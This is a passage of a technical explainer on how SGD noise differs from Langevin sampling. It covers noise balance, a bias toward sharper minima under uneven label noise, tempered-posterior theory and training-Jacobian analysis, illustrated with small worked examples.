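Some kinds of noise do make the probability of a region depend on its volume. In Langevin dynamics, the sampler from earlier sections, each step is

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) · z

T is a temperature that sets the strength of the noise, and z contains one draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight. With small steps and enough time, the probability density of the weights w becomes proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). Two regions with the same constant loss then have probabilities proportional to their volumes. If we add the penalty (T/2σ²)‖w‖² to the loss, the probabilities are instead proportional to the volumes weighted by a starting distribution with standard deviation σ.

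This result requires noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point, and enough time to cross between regions. The time to climb over a barrier of height ΔL grows like exp(ΔL/T), so with a barrier of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.001 the factor is about 10⁴³. Until the weights cross, the starting point determines which region they are in. There may also be no long-run distribution. In the two-weight network without a penalty, the low-loss region has infinite area, and the weights drift along it forever.

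### How the noise in SGD differs

SGD's noise comes from the differences between training examples, so its strength and direction depend on the weights. In the two-weight network, every example's gradient has the form g · (b, a), where g is the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the product ab. The noise therefore pushes the weights across the curve of minima, not directly along it. Each step also multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²ḡ², where ḡ is the batch average of g, so the imbalance slowly shrinks as long as gradients differ between batches.

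For example, suppose there are two training examples, both with input 1, with targets 0 and 2. The average loss is again lowest where ab = 1, but at those points g is 1 for one example and −1 for the other. With one example per step and a step size of 0.01, each step removes about 0.01% of the imbalance, so the imbalance halves in about 7,000 steps. SGD ends near (1, 1), the flattest copy.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) proves a general version of this law for losses with a rescaling symmetry. In its experiment with two weights, plain gradient descent conserved the imbalance, SGD drove it to zero, and gradient descent with Langevin noise made it grow without limit. Even weak SGD noise eventually removes the imbalance, so solutions with equal training loss are not equally likely to be found. SGD also ends on a line, which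 has no volume, so it cannot be sampling points in proportion to volume.

The effect stops when the network fits every example perfectly under squared loss, because every example's gradient is then zero. With no noise to move it, SGD stays at the first perfect fit it reaches. With a single training example, the two-weight network has no such noise at any point.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that SGD favours minima that are flat relative to the Fisher information. They assume that the training loss is zero at every minimum and that the noise there is a positive multiple of a Fisher matrix with no flat directions. These assumptions contradict each other, because SGD has no noise where the training loss is zero.

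In networks that still have gradient noise, no simple formula replaces exp(−L/T). Huang and Deng explain that SGD's noise tends to be strongest along directions of high curvature, which usually helps SGD leave sharp minima. But probability can keep circulating through weight space after the training loss has levelled off, so the long-run distribution need not depend on the loss alone. They also cite a result by Mori and co-authors that the escape rate from a minimum depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier rather than on the barrier's height. If so, estimates based on exp(ΔL/T) can be badly wrong about which minima SGD leaves.

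### When SGD prefers sharper solutions

In networks with several outputs, SGD's noise does not always lead to the flattest copy, as the earlier results of Xu and colleagues showed. The reason is that with small steps SGD behaves as if it were minimizing

L(w) + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradients).

Among minima with equal loss, it is therefore biased toward those where the gradients fluctuate least. For squared loss, the trace of the Hessian sums each output's sensitivity to changes in the weights. The gradient fluctuation sums the same sensitivities after multiplying each by the label noise in that output. The two quantities are proportional only if all outputs have equally noisy labels.

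For example, a two-layer linear network learns to copy two inputs to two outputs, with one hidden unit for each. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both outputs, SGD ends at the flattest solution, where the trace is 8. If the standard deviation is 10 in the second output, their formula gives a trace of 18.7. The noisy labels disturb every weight into the second output, including the weight from the first hidden unit, which should be zero. SGD reduces this disturbance by shrinking the first unit's incoming weight from 1 to about 0.37, which weakens its signal, and compensates by raising its weight to the first output from 1 to about 2.7.

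The effect depends on SGD's noise. When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent midway through training, sharpness stopped rising. They suggest that language models may show the same effect, because common words such as "the" are easy to predict and nouns and verbs are not, which makes the label noise very uneven.

All the minima in their linear model compute the same function, so the result is about which of these minima SGD finds, not which function it learns. The result also assumes small steps and long training, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether large steps would suppress the preference for sharper minima.

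### A posterior adjusted for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to keep the link to volume by adding a correction for how easily SGD can move. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss weights are the pores. Within a region where the local learning coefficient λ is roughly constant, they derive a long-run density q(w) for SGD that satisfies

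posterior(w) ∝ p(w) · q(w)^(mD),

where p(w) is the prior density, m the number of training examples and D a diffusion coefficient. Raising probabilities to a power in this way is called tempering. For instance, suppose two equally large groups of solutions have posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%, and p(w) is uniform. If mD is 2, SGD finds them with probabilities of 75% and 25%.

The diffusion coefficient has the form

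D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s),

where ξ is the distance scale at which one describes the motion, and s measures how fast the set of weights that SGD can reach grows over time. The coefficient λ describes how much low-loss volume there is, and s describes how much of it SGD can get to.

To test the theory, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network on a toy problem with two crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. They approximated the posterior with Langevin sampling. SGD's raw cluster frequencies differed from the posterior, with one cluster appearing too often, but the two almost agreed after tempering (KL divergence 0.009).

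This is weak evidence for a general law, since they chose ξ by comparing the fit of different values and had only a few cluster probabilities to match. They also used the theory to predict how far the weights move late in training, and found close fits for image classifiers and language models with up to 33 million weights. But those fits test the slow diffusion, not the link to the posterior.

The derivation also assumes that batches are large and that SGD reaches its long-run distribution. It describes the distribution within one region, so it does not establish how likely training is to end in that region rather than another.

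### The mass of starting weights

All of these effects are included in the probability of being found, which is the mass of starting weights from which training leads to a function f:

∫ 1[M(E(w)) = f] p(w) dw

Here E(w) is the point where training from w ends, and M gives the function at that point. Without E, the formula would be the prior mass P(f).

For the two-weight network and very small steps, we can calculate this mass exactly. Suppose the starting values of a and b are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. If a starts negative, the hidden unit is off at the training input, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. If a is positive but b is below −a, then a falls to zero before b becomes positive, and the unit switches off. From all other starts, training reaches a minimum that computes max(x, 0). These starts cover 135 of the 360 degrees around the origin,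 so their mass is 37.5%. The low-loss strip has a prior probability of only about 1.3% when the bell curve's standard deviation is 1 and the cutoff is 0.005.

This mass depends on the coordinates we train in. If we set a = 10u and train u instead, without changing the distribution of a, the condition on b becomes b > −a/10. The mass falls to 26.6%, but the prior probability of the strip stays the same.

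In larger networks, counting training runs works only for common functions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) instead studies what training does to a small ball of starting weights. The training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights, turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Its singular values show how much training stretches or shrinks the ball in each direction. In the linear model at the start of this section, they are 1 and 0, because training preserves differences in w₁ − w₂ and erases differences in w₁ + w₂.

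Belrose and Scherlis computed this matrix for a network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits. About 3,000 singular values were extremely close to 1, so training left changes to the starting weights in those directions almost unaltered. Training magnified changes in about 500 other directions, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and shrank them in about 750.

The 3,000 directions that training left alone had almost no effect on predictions for test images, but they affected predictions for images of random noise. The network's response to inputs very unlike its training data therefore depends partly on random starting values that training never changes. The 3,000 directions overlapped strongly between runs with different starting weights, and even between runs with correct and shuffled labels. They almost disappeared when Belrose and Scherlis trained on random noise instead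 of digits.

For the 3,000 directions, the result fits the idea that training preserves the starting distribution wherever the data impose no constraint, as in the linear model. It does not give the mass of starting weights that lead to any given function, because the Jacobian describes only the neighbourhood of one start, and the mass depends on every start that leads to the function, including those in separate parts of weight space. That neighbourhood can also be small. In the most magnified direction, the linear approximation broke down for changes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 in size, although in a typical unaffected direction it held for changes as large as 1,000. Finding the singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days for a network with 61,706 weights.
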